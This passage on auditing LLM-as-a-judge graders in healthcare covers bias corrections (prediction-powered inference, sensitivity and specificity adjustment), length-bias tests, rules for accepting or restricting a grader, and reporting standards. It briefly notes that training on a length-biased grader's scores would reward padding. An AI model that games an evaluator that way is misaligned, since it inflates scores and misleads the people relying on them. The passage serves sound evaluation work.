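Even when a judge agrees well with experts, comparing two systems by its scores can show a difference that doesn't exist. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, these false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant. With yes-or-no verdicts, the false positive rate fell as agreement rose, but at a kappa of 0.81 it could still be about 37% instead of the intended 5%.

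The remedy is prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a random sample that experts have also rated. In its simplest form,

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (expert − judge) on the expert-rated answers

Arawjo's demonstration uses artificial data with a built-in length bias. The judge's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, and its scores showed no difference between two versions of a feedback tool (−0.08 points out of 25). After a correction based on 15 rated items per version, the version that wrote shorter feedback scored 1.43 points higher (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

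Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 expert ratings per system. That may be enough to correct an average, but it leaves a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on a subgroup's accuracy.

For verdicts of "met" and "not met", *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for sensitivity, the share of met criteria that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of failed criteria that it rejects. The standard correction is

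true share met = (judge's share met + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge marks 80% of criteria as met, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the corrected share is 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. But if the specificity was estimated from only 50 failed criteria, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.74, which puts the corrected share between 63% and 78%. The reported interval has to include this uncertainty.

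The judge's error rates may also differ between the systems being compared. If a judge accepts more wrong answers when they are long, its specificity is lower for a wordy system, and a correction based on error rates from a terse system would leave the wordy one overrated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how much the judge's quality differs between models before applying one correction to all of them.

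### Accept, restrict, repair or reject

The auditor should set the limits before seeing the results. Suppose the invented audit required at least 75% accuracy in both length groups and allowed padding to reverse verdicts at most 5 percentage points more often than a neutral rewrite. The grader passes a test if the whole interval meets the limit and fails if none of it does. If the interval crosses the limit, the auditor should test more cases. This grader fails both tests, because the interval for the group with 65% accuracy ends at 70% and the interval for padding starts at 11 points.

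Restricting the grader's use is harder than it looks because users can't tell beforehand which cases fall in the weak subgroup, where the shorter answer is better. They can see only which answer the grader chose, and that gives no useful warning of an error. In the audit, the grader was right 86% of the 770 times it chose the longer answer and 85% of the 230 times it chose the shorter one.

If the longer answer is better only half the time and the grader's accuracy in each group stays the same, its choices of the shorter answer will be right 93% of the time and its choices of the longer one 73%. Clinicians could then review only the verdicts that favor the longer answer, though those would be 65% of the total. Another restriction is to use the grader only on answers of similar length, after testing it on enough such pairs.

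In their review of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues suggest a "silent mode" trial for an evaluator that passes the tests or has a workable restriction on its use. The evaluator grades real cases, but clinicians don't see the verdicts, so care doesn't change. This can reveal problems that archived cases don't contain.

A repaired evaluator is a new evaluator and needs a new audit on fresh pairs. If developers will train on its scores, it also needs a repeat audit of the trained model's answers. Developers should not train on the invented grader's scores in its current state, because that would reward padding. If repairs fail and no restriction is practical, the auditor should reject the grader.

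*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixed limits. Under its framework, a judge at any level of clinical risk should not be deployed unless it passes tests for position, scoring format and length. To pass the length test, the correlation between length and score must be below 0.2 on answers of controlled quality. The invented grader fails this test because, with its two length groups weighted equally, it chooses the longer answer 65% of the time and the shorter one 35%, a correlation of 0.30 between being longer and winning.

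These limits are proposed as starting points, not validated standards. The length limit is probably too lenient for an evaluator used in training. A grader that prefers the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time has a correlation of 0.10 and would pass, yet training can greatly amplify a preference of that size. Even a lenient test improves on current practice. Of the 49 healthcare studies in the review, 36 reported no bias testing and only one tested for length.

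### What the report must contain

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the nearest standard in medical AI, developed with more than 240 participants. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, so an auditor of an AI evaluator has to adapt it. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes the intended sample size and the reason for it, a table of the model's results against the reference standard, how any external data differ, and whether the outputs are stored for later inspection.

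*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest official guidance for AI judges. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends checking judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, choosing the number of test items with a power analysis, and keeping full logs of the judge's work. It draws on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices in this area as only beginning to emerge.

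Combining these with Arawjo's checklist and the tests for shortcuts, an audit report should contain:

- the evaluator's intended use, and the limits the auditor set in advance
- its exact version, prompt and settings, the dates of the tests and the stored outputs
- where the cases came from, how the auditor sampled them, why there were that many, and which ones anyone had used for tuning
- who the experts were, whether they could see the evaluator's verdicts, how often they abstained and how well they agreed with one another
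- counts of the evaluator's verdicts against the experts', overall and for each subgroup, with intervals
- every cue tested, including those that had no effect, and the correction for multiple tests
- each edit with its control, some examples, and the experts' check that the edit did what the auditor intended
- how any new source differed from the original one in its cases, experts and mix of cues
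- the tests that the auditor could not run, and the reason
- the decision, its conditions, and the changes that would require a new audit, such as a new model version or an updated clinical guideline

Reporting the full list of cues, the controlled edits and the tests that were not run goes beyond the official guidance, which calls for checks on bias but does not prescribe these experiments. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether the evaluator passed a test for a shortcut or was never tested for it.

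Readers also need some assurance that the auditor did not choose the limits or cases to suit the results. Gumus froze 52 answers for physicians to grade and published a cryptographic fingerprint of the sample, which would reveal any later change. The published protocol also specifies that, of two judges, the one with the higher macro-F1 against the physicians will become the primary judge. The November 2026 version appeared before any physician had graded an answer, so the judges' results against the physicians could not have influenced that rule.
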